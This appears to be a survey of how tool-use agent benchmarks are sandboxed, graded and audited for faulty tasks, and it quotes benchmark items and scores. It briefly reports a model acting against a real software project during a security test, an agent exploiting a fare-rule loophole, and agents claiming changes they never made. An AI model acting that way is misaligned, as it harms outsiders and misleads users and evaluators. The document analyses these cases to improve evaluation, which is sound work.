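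Some changes can't be reversed. A script can delete a sent message from the sender's mailbox, but the recipient may already have read it.

### Simulated applications

A simulated application is a program, usually with a small database, that imitates a service such as a calendar or a payment app. τ-bench and MCP-Persona both use simulated applications. Resetting one can be as simple as reloading its database. Designers can also fill it with made-up private messages and payments, so no real person's data is needed.

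Li and colleagues argue that simplified artificial data greatly reduces realism. Real software has many behaviours that a simulation's author may never think to include. For example, a search might return far more text than the agent can read, or ignore a filter without warning. An agent that tries a sensible function the author left out will fail, as it would under replay. But unlike a recording, a simulation can respond correctly to new combinations of the functions it has.

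The division between real and simulated software isn't always clear. Li and colleagues mark AppWorld as having a real environment in their comparison of benchmarks, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a high-fidelity simulation.

A simulation's realism depends on which details its author copies. MCP-Persona's calendar accepts only internal user IDs, an inconvenience that many real office systems share. A calendar that accepted names would have removed most of the work from the task about Zhao's meeting.

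Simulation is most useful where neither a safe live account nor suitable open-source software exists. A benchmark can't reasonably let an agent send real payments, and few people would let strangers use their private messages for testing. For email or online shops, where real software can be run locally, a local copy is usually more realistic than a simulation and takes a moderate amount of extra work.

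### Protecting people outside the test

A mistake on a live service can affect someone who never agreed to take part. If the HR task used real email addresses, an agent could mistakenly send rejections to ten people who had never applied for a job. Toolathlon's local mail server keeps such messages among invented accounts. Kamiński and colleagues require every server that can change data to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect.

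Agents with open internet access can also cause harm unrelated to the tools their task needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that a model had acted against a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July, although no real-world harm resulted. AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm no matter how a model behaves.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and will now require a specific reason for doing so. The same rule suits tool-use benchmarks because many tasks need only a few known services. The containers in MCP-Atlas already restrict network access in this way.

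Read-only tasks are less risky, but they still use other people's services. An agent that repeats the same search hundreds of times can exhaust a shared quota or slow down a small public site. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that MCP-Atlas originally set no strict limit on calls. The later budget of 100 calls per task also reduces the load on these services. Designers who expect many teams to run their benchmark can reduce it further by hosting copies of the public data that the tasks use most.

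## How is success graded when many routes are valid?

The simplest way to grade a run is to compare the agent's tool calls with a recorded solution. In the task about Jane Castleman's paper, only the last of the three recorded calls depends on an earlier one, so an agent can make them in three different orders. The agent can also use the page fetcher instead of the arXiv search, which makes six possible routes, not counting those with extra calls. A grader that required the recorded sequence would fail five of the six.

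Ignoring the order of the calls would let two of those five routes pass, but not the three that use the page fetcher. Grading by matching calls can also pass a bad run, because an agent that makes all three calls and then reports the wrong campaign still matches the list.

Benchmark designers therefore look for something all successful runs have in common, such as the facts in the final answer or the data the agent leaves in the services.

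| Method | Examples | What the grader examines | What makes the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rubric | MCP-Atlas | The final answer | A language model |
| State check | Toolathlon, MCPMark | The data in the services after the run | A script |
| Fresh lookup | MCP-Universe | The answer or end state, against current data | A script |
| Parallel reference run | LiveMCP-101 | The agent's output, against a reference output | A language model |
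| Effect checkpoints | DynamicMCPBench | The tool calls and their results | A program |
| Judging the whole run | LiveMCPBench, MCP-Bench | The record of the run | A language model |

### Checking the answer fact by fact

In MCP-Atlas, a language model compares the agent's final answer with one claim at a time. A claim scores 1 if the answer states the fact correctly, 0.5 if it covers the fact in part, and 0 if the fact is missing or wrong. The task's *coverage* is the average:

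coverage = sum of the claim scores / number of claims

A task passes if its coverage is at least 0.75. Scale AI publishes the scores of two models on the Castleman task. The last column below shows illustrative scores for a hypothetical answer that names only one of the three tied campaigns.

| Claim | GLM 4.5 | GPT-5 | One campaign only (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's title | 1 | 1 | 1 |
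| The abstract | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie at 15% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Their starting dates | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Their localities | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coverage | 2/5 = 0.4 | 5/5 = 1.0 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Result | Fail | Pass | Fail |

GPT-5 gave the earliest of the three campaigns as its main answer and listed the other two in a note. An agent that left out the note would still have answered the question, since the user asked for one campaign, but it would probably fail, because even half a point for giving the 15% rate would raise its coverage only to 0.7. An agent that mentioned the tie but gave details of just one campaign would score 4/5 = 0.8 and pass.

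A careful colleague would mention the tie, so it is reasonable to reward an agent for noticing it. But the user didn't ask for ties, and the result depends almost entirely on this one fact. The author could have avoided the problem by changing the data so that one campaign clearly won.

The rubric can also be too lenient on this task. An answer with the paper's title and all three campaigns but no abstract would score 0.8 and pass, although the abstract was the first thing the user asked for. Every claim has the same weight, so the rubric can't treat some facts as essential.

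The number of claims affects how strict the grading is. An agent can miss one claim completely and still pass a task with four claims, but not a task with three. The task about the game AssaultCube has three claims, two years and the difference between them, but the user wants only the difference. A strict judge would give the correct answer "7 years" a coverage of 0.33, because it states neither year. Bandi and colleagues say that the score doesn't depend on an answer's length or style, but acknowledge that terse and wordy answers can produce borderline cases.

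They tested how much the 0.75 threshold matters by recalculating the pass rates of 13 models at a lower and a higher threshold. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Pass rate at 0.65 | At 0.75 | At 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 62.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 44.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 Pro | 54.8% | 43.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 7.2% | 3.5% |

Changing the threshold changes the pass rates a lot but the ranking very little, with rank correlations of at least 0.98 between any two thresholds. Among the leading models, o3 Pro moves the most, rising from fifth place to third at a threshold of 0.65. A lower threshold helps o3 Pro more than it helps GPT-5 because o3 Pro earns more partial credit, with an average coverage of 66.9% compared with 61.7%.

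This test doesn't show whether the claims themselves are fair. The one-campaign answer, with a coverage of 0.6, would fail at all three thresholds.

A claims rubric lets agents take any route to an answer, including answering from memory. The judge also checks only the claims in the rubric, so an answer that contains every required fact can pass even if it adds an invented one about something the rubric doesn't cover.

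### Checking what the agent left behind

When a task requires a change, the agent's own account is weak evidence that it made the change. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks a support agent to add a quiet-room preference to a hotel booking. The agent finds the reservation and says it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty. Microsoft built ThinkingBox to catch such cases.

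A state check reads the resulting data directly from the service. In MCPMark, the run ends when the model replies without calling another tool. A script then inspects the service, and the task passes only if every required condition holds. In Toolathlon's homework task, such a script can look up each student's grade in Canvas and compare it with the correct one. The check is the same whether the agent ran the students' files one at a time or wrote a program to test them all.

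The designer still has to decide how much of the final state to compare. If the script for the HR task compared everything, including the emails, with one stored end state, it would fail an agent for choosing a different subject line. If it checked only for the ten new candidates and the four rejections, it would pass an agent that had also deleted the list of job positions. A script can avoid both errors by checking the required changes flexibly and then confirming that everything else still matches the initial state.

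Li and colleagues argue that fixed rules are much more reliable and reproducible than model judges. Fixed rules are more reproducible because the same end state always gets the same result, but this means a script with a mistake repeats it on every run. If the script requires something the user never asked for, all three attempts by every model will fail in the same way, and the task will look hard. A model judge's mistakes are more likely to vary between runs, so repeated attempts can reveal some of them.

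Scripts also need an output they can inspect. If the user wants a change and an explanation of it, a state check can confirm the change but not whether the explanation is true. Designers can ask the agent to save its answer to a file, which makes the request slightly less natural, or they can combine the state check with a few claims.

A script that can't reach a service shouldn't mark the run as failed. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, ThinkingBox gives each run a pass or a fail but reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them against the agent. It is best to repeat the affected run, because leaving it out can bias the score. Long tasks make more calls, so they are more likely to hit a fault. If they are also harder, the remaining runs will make the agent look better than it is.

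The errors from strict state checks are mostly false failures, because a benchmark author can rarely list every acceptable end state. A false pass usually means that the checking script didn't inspect something, such as an unwanted side effect.

### Looking up the answer at grading time

For questions about current data, such as the number of open issues in a code repository, Luo and colleagues' evaluators look up the answer after the agent finishes. Some of Toolathlon's scripts do the same.

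MCP-Universe has 84 different evaluators of three types. Forty-eight are dynamic and fetch current data, such as the weather or the price of a future flight. Another 32 are static and check facts that don't change, such as historical share prices. The remaining four check whether the agent followed the required output format. A task usually combines several evaluators, and the agent has to satisfy all of them.

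An evaluator can also check a property instead of an exact answer. In map tasks, one kind of check confirms that a stop is the right type of place. If a user wants a route with a stop at a museum, any suitable museum can pass, and the task author doesn't have to list them all.

A grading program can only compare answers it can parse. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 98% of the format checks, o3 passed 74%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 51%, so some agents may have found the right information but failed because of how they presented it. Such a failure is fair if other software has to read the output, but closer to a false failure if only a person will read it.

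Requiring every check to pass can also change how models rank. Claude Sonnet 4 satisfied slightly more evaluators than Grok-4 on average (50.6% against 49.0%) but completed fewer tasks (29.4% against 33.3%). A benchmark that gave partial credit would have ranked Claude Sonnet 4 above Grok-4.

Luo and colleagues reject model judges partly because a model's knowledge is fixed, while many of their tasks depend on current data. They also argue that judges hallucinate and favor certain writing styles. The argument about current data applies only to a judge that relies on its memory, since a designer can look up the current answer and give it to the judge.

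A tolerance can prevent false failures when the data changes between the agent's query and the evaluator's, but it can also let outdated answers pass. If a share price is allowed to differ by up to 1%, an agent that reports yesterday's closing price will often pass, even if the user needed today's price.

### Running a reference solution at the same time

*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge current data by running a reference solution alongside the agent. One of its 101 tasks is to create a file with the titles and addresses of the five newest open issues in the Kubernetes code repository. A stored answer would soon be out of date, but the steps for finding the answer stay the same.

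The method has four steps:

1. Before testing, the model o3 drafts a plan that lists the tool calls, their arguments and the code for extracting the answer. Experts correct the plan and check it in at least three runs. The corrections took about 120 hours for the whole benchmark.
2. During the test, GPT-4.1 follows this plan on the live services and produces a reference output.
3. The tested agent works on the same request at the same time, without the plan.
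4. A judge, also GPT-4.1, compares the two outputs and gives the agent's result a score from 1 to 5.

Only a score of 5 counts as success. For a separate average, Yin and colleagues convert each score s to (s − 1)/4, so a 4 becomes 0.75. Qwen3-235B averaged 42.6% on this measure but succeeded on 22.8% of tasks. The judge also scores the agent's route, but that score doesn't affect success, so an agent can ignore the plan's route and still succeed.

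The two runs can still produce different lists if someone opens a Kubernetes issue between their queries. The judge might then give the agent a 4, which counts as a failure.

The plan can also include choices that the user never made. In one task, a father wants rooms within a 12-minute walk of a basketball arena, which is 1 km at 5 km/h. Suppose the plan uses straight-line distance and the agent uses distance along the streets. The agent's list would be shorter and arguably better, but it would differ from the reference.

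GPT-4.1 is also among the 18 models that Yin and colleagues tested. For that entry, the same model produces both the answer and the reference, then compares them. If it misreads a tool result in the same way both times, the outputs will match and the judge may pass a wrong answer.

Researchers disagree about whether judging an agent's output against a reference run counts as verification. Yin and colleagues describe LiveMCP-101's reference outputs as objectively verifiable. Li and colleagues list the benchmark among those without verifiable execution, because they require a check of the final state for that label. The reference run gives the judge a definite basis for comparison, but a model still makes the comparison.

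### Checking effects along the way

DynamicMCPBench's scorer searches the run's record for the effects listed in a task's checkpoints. Kamiński and colleagues use two kinds of checkpoint. A *tool-effect* checkpoint requires a successful call to one of a set of accepted tools, sometimes with particular arguments. A *value-produced* checkpoint requires certain text to appear in a tool result or in the final message.

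In the task comparing Apple, Microsoft and Google, for example, one checkpoint requires a call for earnings with the period set to "quarterly". The agent can meet the task's checkpoints in any order. A task can specify an order when one effect depends on another, but few do.

A task can also list forbidden effects, such as deleting a record or writing to the wrong place, and any one of them fails the run, whatever else the agent achieved. A grader that checks only the answer would miss these effects. A state check might miss them too if the agent deleted a record and then created an identical one, but the log of calls would still contain the deletion.

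This scoring can be literal. For example, the sixth checkpoint in the stock task requires the final message to contain the names of the three companies and the terms "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet". The user asked about "financial health", so an agent could reasonably use that phrase instead of "fundamentals", and a program that looks for the exact word would fail the agent.

The scorer also barely checks whether the agent's conclusion is right. In the stock task, an agent could retrieve all the data, include the required words, and tell the user that the weakest of the three companies is the strongest, and no checkpoint would catch the error.

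Effect checkpoints tend to fail good runs much more often than they pass bad ones, because of missing alternatives, unnecessary requirements and the limits of replay.

### Letting a model judge the whole run

In LiveMCPBench, by Mo and colleagues, the judge receives the request, a list of *key points*, the full record of the agent's searches and tool calls, and the tool descriptions. Key points are subtasks or conditions that a successful run must satisfy. The judge then marks the run as a success or a failure.

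For a request to convert a video to MP3, the key points might be that the agent found the right video and saved its audio as an MP3. The judge can read what a tool does and what it returned, so it can accept a tool that the task's author never considered. For tasks about weather or news, it can use the data in the record as evidence, so nobody has to store the correct answer in advance.

But the judge has no independent way to check the facts. If a tool returns last year's figures and the agent presents them as current, the judge may not notice. Mo and colleagues compared several models as judges and found that the choice matters a great deal. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people most often, while DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-32B agreed only 60% to 70% of the time. The researchers suspect that these three had trouble with long runs.

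They also tested whether people need to write the key points. On the runs of Claude Sonnet 4, most judges agreed with people more often when a model, rather than a person, had written the key points. This suggests that designers can extend the benchmark with less human work. However, with 95 tasks and agreement near 80%, the margin of error is about eight points, so small differences between the two kinds of key points could be chance.

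MCP-Bench's scores from 1 to 10 depend more on the judge's taste than pass-or-fail grades do. Bandi and colleagues object that judges of overall quality may score a wordy answer differently from a short, correct one. Giving the judge a list of key points limits this effect because the judge has to look for particular results.

A model judge is less likely than a script to fail an agent for taking an unexpected route. But it is probably more likely to pass an unsuccessful run that looks convincing, since much of what it reads is the agent's own description of its work.

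### How often do graders agree with people?

Three of these benchmarks report how often the automatic grader and human annotators reached the same result:

| Benchmark | Agreement | What people assessed |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 78% | The claims in 100 randomly chosen tasks |
| DynamicMCPBench | 74% | 750 runs by one model |
| LiveMCPBench | 79% or 81% | Runs by the two Claude models |

Mo and colleagues report 81.05% agreement between judge and humans in their introduction and 78.95% in their results, apparently for the same judge. The three benchmarks' agreement figures can't show which grader is best, because people assessed different things in each study. For MCP-Atlas, three annotators rated each claim on the three-step scale, and Bandi and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with the majority rating. The other two studies compared a single pass-or-fail verdict for each run.

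Kamiński and colleagues publish the full breakdown, which is much more informative than the percentage. Some runs had more than one annotator, so the 750 runs produced 975 assessments:

| | People pass it | People fail it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes it | 488 | 26 | 514 |
| Scorer fails it | 230 | 231 | 461 |
| Total | 718 | 257 | 975 |

The scorer agreed with people on 719 of the 975 assessments, and a grader that passed every run would have agreed on 718. But the scorer passed only 26 of the 257 runs that people rejected, while the other grader would have passed all of them. The agreement rate doesn't show this difference because it counts wrongly passing a run the same as wrongly failing one.

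People agreed with 95% of the scorer's passing grades but disagreed with half of its failing grades (230 of 461). They passed 74% of the assessed runs, while the scorer passed 53%.

Kamiński and colleagues also cite a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 as evidence that the scoring is reliable. But this figure measures how consistently the annotators judged the scorer, not how often the scorer was right. All the runs came from one model, so the study can't show whether the scorer is equally strict with other models. If the scorer fails unusual routes more often than common ones, it could lower the rank of models that tend to take unusual routes.

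An optional model judge in the same benchmark would correct little of this. In the test on 4,500 missed tool requirements, each of the four judging models found an equivalent effect only about 5% of the time, while people reversed the verdict on half of the failed runs they assessed. The first figure counts requirements and the second counts runs, and the models were told to say no unless the evidence was clear. Still, the gap suggests that unlisted tools explain only part of the scorer's strictness. Other likely causes are unnecessary requirements, value checkpoints (which this judge doesn't review) and lenient annotators.

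LiveMCPBench needs a similar breakdown. Its judge passed about 75% of the runs by the two Claude models. If people passed the same share, a judge that passed every run would agree with them about 75% of the time, only a few points below the published agreement rate.

The 78% for MCP-Atlas is also hard to translate into an error rate for whole tasks. If it applies to single claims and disagreements are independent, the judge would match people on every claim in a five-claim task 29% of the time (0.78⁵). Many disagreements would not change the result, for example when the judge gives half a point instead of a full one and the task still passes. Bandi and colleagues don't report how often the judge and people disagreed about whether a task passed, or which of them was more lenient. The test also predates Scale AI's upgrade of the judge, so the current rate may differ.

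### Solutions that the author didn't foresee

Most of these methods can handle a new route to an expected result, but they work less well when an agent reaches a different result that may be just as good.

Anthropic described such a case when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In the airline part of τ²-bench, a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow this, so the benchmark counts refusal as the correct response. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the booking to a higher cabin, which made it changeable, and then changed the flights. Anthropic called this solution legitimate, but the benchmark scored it as a failure.

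Whether this was a false failure depends on the rule's purpose. If the airline wants customers to pay more for flexibility, the agent served both the customer and the airline well by selling an upgrade. But if the rule is meant to prevent these changes, the agent used a loophole that a good employee would have left alone. The rule's wording doesn't make its purpose clear, so the task's author should either state the purpose or accept both outcomes.

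Asking two people to solve the task might not have revealed the problem, because both could have read the rule and refused. A state check would have accepted the upgrade only if the author had thought to list it. A model judge with the full record doesn't need such a list, so it could have accepted the upgrade, but it could also accept a harmful loophole that the agent described persuasively.

Since authors can't foresee every solution, they need a way to correct the grader after testing begins. Failed runs by strong models are a good place to start, especially when several models fail in the same way. If reviewers find the result acceptable, they can add it to the grader and rescore every model. This requires the harness to save the end state and the tool calls as well as the score. A model judge can pick out failures for people to review, without changing any scores itself.

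Reviewing only failures would bias scores upward, because corrections could only raise them. In the DynamicMCPBench study, reversing all 230 disputed failures would raise the pass rate to 76% (744 of 975 runs). Human reviewers passed only 74%, because they also rejected 26 runs that the scorer had passed. The bias is small here because the scorer is strict, but it would be larger with a lenient grader. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of passes.

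## How do designers tell an impossible task from a hard one?

When every agent fails a task, the task may be too hard for current agents or it may be impossible, and the score is zero either way. A task is *hard* if at least one honest run could pass it with the agent's tools, data and limits. It is *impossible* if no such run exists, either because the work can't be done under those conditions or because the grader rejects correct work.

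### What makes a task impossible

A task may be impossible because the agent lacks a tool or a credential. In the task about Jane Castleman's paper, for example, the agent could not retrieve the campaign records with an expired Notion access token.

A task may be impossible because the data it needs is missing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about the battery percentage in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The task was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery.

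A task may be impossible because the request contradicts the reference solution or the grader. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found such cases in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. One instruction is to save a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a notation for molecular structure, but the grading script looks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Another names one data file, but the reference solution reads a different one. An agent that follows these instructions fails, as does an agent that answers correctly when the reference answer is wrong.

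A turn limit may also be so low that a task is impossible for some agents but not others. Suppose a user wants 25 records updated, the server updates one record per call, and the limit is 20 turns. An agent that makes one call per turn can't finish, but one that sends several calls per turn can finish easily.

Tu and colleagues sort benchmark faults into four categories with 14 types. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

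| Where the fault is | Types of fault | Example in a multi-service task |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong method, wrong data, wrong output format | The solution counts cancelled orders as sales |
| Grading | Biased judge, check that doesn't match the request, valid outputs left out, wrong tolerance, ignored randomness | The script accepts only one subject line |
| Instructions | Missing information, contradiction, infeasible request | The user wants Friday's report, but no service holds it |
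| Environment | Missing or conflicting software, wrong file path, too few resources | The harness stops the run before the last update |

If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are impossible for every agent, an agent that solves 60% of the others scores 54%, and a perfect agent scores 90%. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A fault that stops only some agents, such as a low turn limit, can change the ranking.

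### Grading the reference solution

The easiest check is to run the reference solution with the agent's tools and credentials, then give the result to the grader, before any model attempts the task. If the solution fails, the task needs repair.

When Kamiński and colleagues applied this check to all 1,845 tasks in DynamicMCPBench, 267 did not pass with their own reference run, including 104 of the 750 tasks the team used to compare models.

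Of those 750 tasks, 31% were not solved by any model. The 104 inconsistent tasks were 4.3 times as likely as the others to be unsolved, so about nine in ten of them were. They make up 14% of the set but about 40% of the unsolved tasks. Removing them would lower the unsolved share from 31% to about 21%, so bad references explain a large part of the problem but not most of it.

About one in ten of the inconsistent tasks were passed by at least one model, so failing this check doesn't prove that a task is impossible. For example, the reference run's final message may lack a required word that a later agent happens to use.

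Kamiński and colleagues report that dropping the 104 tasks raised every model's pass^3 by about six points and left their ranking unchanged. The gain can't have been that large for the weaker models. The lowest-scoring one, smollm3-3b, solved 54 of the 750 tasks (7.2%). Even if all 54 were among the 646 that remained, its score would rise only to 8.4%. Only the 8 of 24 models that started at about 37% or higher could have gained six points.

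The unchanged order is also weaker evidence than it seems. Removing tasks that almost no model passes multiplies every score by nearly the same factor (here 750/646, or 1.16), so the order would have stayed much the same whether the tasks were faulty or just very hard.

The team read 100 of the tasks by hand and judged 95 valid as written, whereas the automatic check rejects about 14%. One possible reason is that the reviewers concentrated on requirements to call a tool. The automatic check also covers requirements for certain text in a result or in the final message, and many of the faults may be in those.

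Passing this check shows only that the grader accepts one solution. The grader may still reject every other good one. If the expected answer came from the reference solution, the check also can't reveal that the answer is wrong.

### Having someone else solve the task

The MCP-Atlas task about a brunch and a museum visit probably contains such an answer. It includes the claim that the walk from The Salty Donut to Vizcaya Museum takes 687.3 minutes, or 11 hours and 27 minutes, which would be 57 km at 5 km/h.

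A mistake with units would explain the figure. Routing software often gives durations in seconds, and 687.3 seconds is 11 minutes and 27 seconds, a believable time for a short trip across Miami. The number alone doesn't prove this, but the agent's tools include a server for OpenStreetMap, a public map database that such software uses.

The review process for MCP-Atlas could easily miss this kind of error. Bandi and colleagues require claims to come only from tool outputs, and a language model checks that the two agree. If a tool returns a wrong number or unit, a claim that copies it will pass, and so will the reference solution. An agent that notices the problem and gives a sensible walking time will contradict the claim.

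A second person who solved the task would probably notice that an 11-hour walk after brunch is implausible. This person should solve the task with only the agent's tools, then check any surprising answer against an outside source.

The second person should not be the one who wrote the solution. Tu and colleagues attribute many lasting faults to *solution fixation*, in which task authors know their own solution so well that its unstated choices seem obvious. In their example from BIXBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis, the question covers all genes that meet a certain condition, but the reference program first drops two samples that the question doesn't mention. Experts had reviewed the task and revised other parts of the benchmark without flagging this problem.

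Reading a task is also a much weaker check than solving it, because a sensible question can still have an incorrect reference answer. Reviewers of DynamicMCPBench judged 99% of its questions valid but only 79% of its reference answers fully correct. They agreed less about the answers than about the questions (0.65 against 0.99 on a scale that corrects for chance), so the 79% is less certain.

DynamicMCPBench doesn't compare an agent's answer with these references, so the errors don't directly lower scores. A benchmark that made this comparison could mark correct answers wrong on about one task in five.

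### Running several strong models

A single legitimate success shows that a task is possible, so designers should check whether any attempt succeeds, as pass@k does, rather than whether the agent succeeds reliably.

The 31% figure for DynamicMCPBench uses the stricter standard, pass^3, which requires a model to succeed on all three attempts. Suppose each of the 24 models has a 30% chance of solving a task on any attempt. Each model then has a 2.7% chance of succeeding three times (0.3³), and there is a 52% chance that none of the 24 does, even though about 22 of the 72 attempts would succeed. Some of the 31% are therefore probably tasks that models solved on some attempts but not on all three.

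A task can be possible even if every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 72 attempts will all fail about 2% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they will all fail 48% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, because models often share the same weaknesses.

Larger models might solve some of the tasks that all 24 tested models failed. Fourteen of the 24 were small, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their failures are weak evidence that a task is impossible. From Anthropic and OpenAI, the team tested only the smaller models Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

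If no model completes a task, the designer can give a capable one the reference steps and ask it to carry them out. If it still fails, the environment or the grader is probably faulty. If it succeeds, the difficulty is in finding the steps, which may be what the task is supposed to test.

### Reading the tasks that every model fails

The designer then has to read the remaining tasks alongside the agents' runs. Similar failures are worth checking first. If models from several companies give the same "wrong" answer, the reference answer may be wrong. If many of the unsolved tasks use the same server, the server may be broken. If the runs all end after the same number of turns, the turn limit may be too low.

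A pattern of failures can still have more than one explanation. In MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues found that calls to financial servers failed up to 45% of the time, often because the servers had strict rules for dates and stock symbols. An agent can learn to follow these rules if the tool's description or error message states them. If neither does, the fault lies more with the benchmark.

They also found that the agent made no tool call in 36% of failed runs, on average across models, and concluded that models often don't recognise that they need tools. But an empty reply from an overloaded model provider could also produce a run with no tool calls, so a designer has to check what the model returned before attributing the failure to it.

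Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, a different team from the one behind MCP-Bench, offer a useful test for separating unclear tasks from difficult ones. The reviewer imagines giving the request to five experienced developers who can't see the grader, and asks whether most of them could reliably produce a solution it accepts. The answer leads to one of three ratings:

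- 0: The request is clear and the grading is fair, however difficult the work is.
- 1: The request has a gap, but a competent person can fill it with some effort.
- 2: Expertise can't fill the gap, or the grading doesn't match the request.

Under this scheme, a task still gets a 0 if all five developers understand it but none can finish it. For a multi-service task, the imagined developers also need access to the services, because a short request can be fair when existing records supply the missing details.

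Designers shouldn't delete a task just because every model fails it. Doing so would leave only tasks that current models can solve and remove the ones most needed to test later models.

### A re-scoring that changed the order

After Scale AI changed the judge and the call limit of MCP-Atlas and added retries in April 2026, some models' scores rose much more than others'. Four models appear in both the original results and the new ones:

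| Model | Original pass rate | After April 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% | +16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% | +15.7 |
| o3 Pro | 43.6% | 44.5% | +0.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro went from eight points behind Claude Opus 4.5 to half a point ahead, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 Pro started almost level and ended 15 points apart. Gemini 3 Pro's lead is effectively a tie, since each score has a margin of error of almost three points. On the public half of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 is still slightly ahead, with 73.4% against 73.0%.

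The cause is unclear, but the settings may not match. Scale AI now lists Claude Opus 4.5 with high reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned on, while Bandi and colleagues list no such settings for these models. For o3 Pro, only the original results list high effort.

Scale AI also doesn't identify the new judge. Its method description still lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, the original judge. That description may be out of date, since the leaderboard's text still lists Claude Opus 4.5 as the top performer with 62.3%.

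The turn limit could have affected models differently. A typical task needs three to six calls, so the old limit of 20 turns was enough for a direct solution. But an agent that explores with one call per turn could run out of turns, while one that sends several calls together would not. Scale AI gives this as a reason for changing the limit. Retries could also help some models more than others, because an agent that gives up after one error loses more than one that tries again.

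Scale AI could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. It could measure the judge's effect without rerunning any agents by giving the saved original answers to the new judge. Rerunning the agents with retries but the old turn limit would then show how much the temporary errors mattered.

Whatever the cause, Gemini 3 Pro now passes about 160 more of the 1,000 tasks. A reader who saw only the original results could have concluded that those tasks were too hard for it.

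### How common are faulty tasks?

Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit, an agent that reads a task's instructions, environment, reference answer and grading code, and reports faults with evidence. They ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. In the 23 agent and tool-use benchmarks, 20.6% of tasks had a major fault.

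Toolathlon did much worse than average. The auditor reported major faults in 44 of its 108 tasks, only minor faults in 47, and none in the other 17. It found no major faults in any of the 114 tasks in the telecom part of τ²-bench. The audit did not include MCP-Atlas, DynamicMCPBench, MCP-Universe or MCPMark, so its evidence on multi-service tasks comes mostly from Toolathlon.

A fault rated major doesn't always make a task impossible, because the rating also covers graders that accept too much. In one Toolathlon task, the user wants the names of three researchers who match a profile, but the grading script checks for only two, so a careless agent could pass more easily than it should.

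People also checked 56 of the major findings, drawn from 12 benchmarks including Toolathlon. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate applied to Toolathlon, about 32 of the 44 tasks would still have a major fault, or 30% of the benchmark. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and Wang and colleagues don't give a separate rate for Toolathlon.

Dong and colleagues started from failed runs instead of tasks. They took 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures and asked whether each failure was the agent's fault. Two language models reviewed every run, then two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

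| Benchmark | Failed runs | Agent's fault | Grader rejected a good result | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were false, with a margin of error from about 10% to 22%. Graders caused more than twice as many of these as broken tasks did. The exception was AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web, where agents met broken search engines and CAPTCHAs. Multi-service benchmarks with live search tools could have the same problem.

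WorkArena checks records in ServiceNow, a system for managing office work, and had no false failures in the 24 runs sampled. This supports the use of state checks, but because the sample is small, a true rate as high as about 14% would also fit the result.

None of the five benchmarks uses MCP. The closest figure for a multi-service benchmark comes from DynamicMCPBench, where people would have passed half of the assessed runs that the scorer failed, about three times the rate Dong and colleagues found. Their sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often these benchmarks pass a bad run.

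### What automated auditors get wrong

Automated auditors sometimes report faults that are not real. In one Toolathlon task, the agent fills in a table of image and language models and must prefer official sources. Auto Benchmark Audit reported that, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the grading script accepts only a link to a private user's copy, so an agent that follows the instructions can't pass. Wang and colleagues present this as an example of a finding that the human reviewer rejected.

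False alarms also take time to sort out. Tu and colleagues used their tool, BenchGuard, to have five language models audit 50 BIXBench tasks, which produced 383 findings. Of these, 272 did not match any fault that experts had already corrected. After less than an hour of sorting, the team judged 24 of the 272 to be strong candidates for new faults, which represented five distinct problems.

Auditors miss faults as well. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, corrected 21 faults. Auto Benchmark Audit had fully identified 14 of them and partly identified three more. In BIXBench, the best single model found 13 of the 24 faults that experts had corrected, and the five models together found 20. Using several models catches more faults but also produces more false alarms.

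An auditor's findings also depend on the evidence it has. Auto Benchmark Audit can check a task's files alone or together with recorded runs. Across the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, the file-only audit found a major fault in only about half of the tasks where the audit with runs found one. Runs can reveal a broken service or a changed website, which the files don't show.

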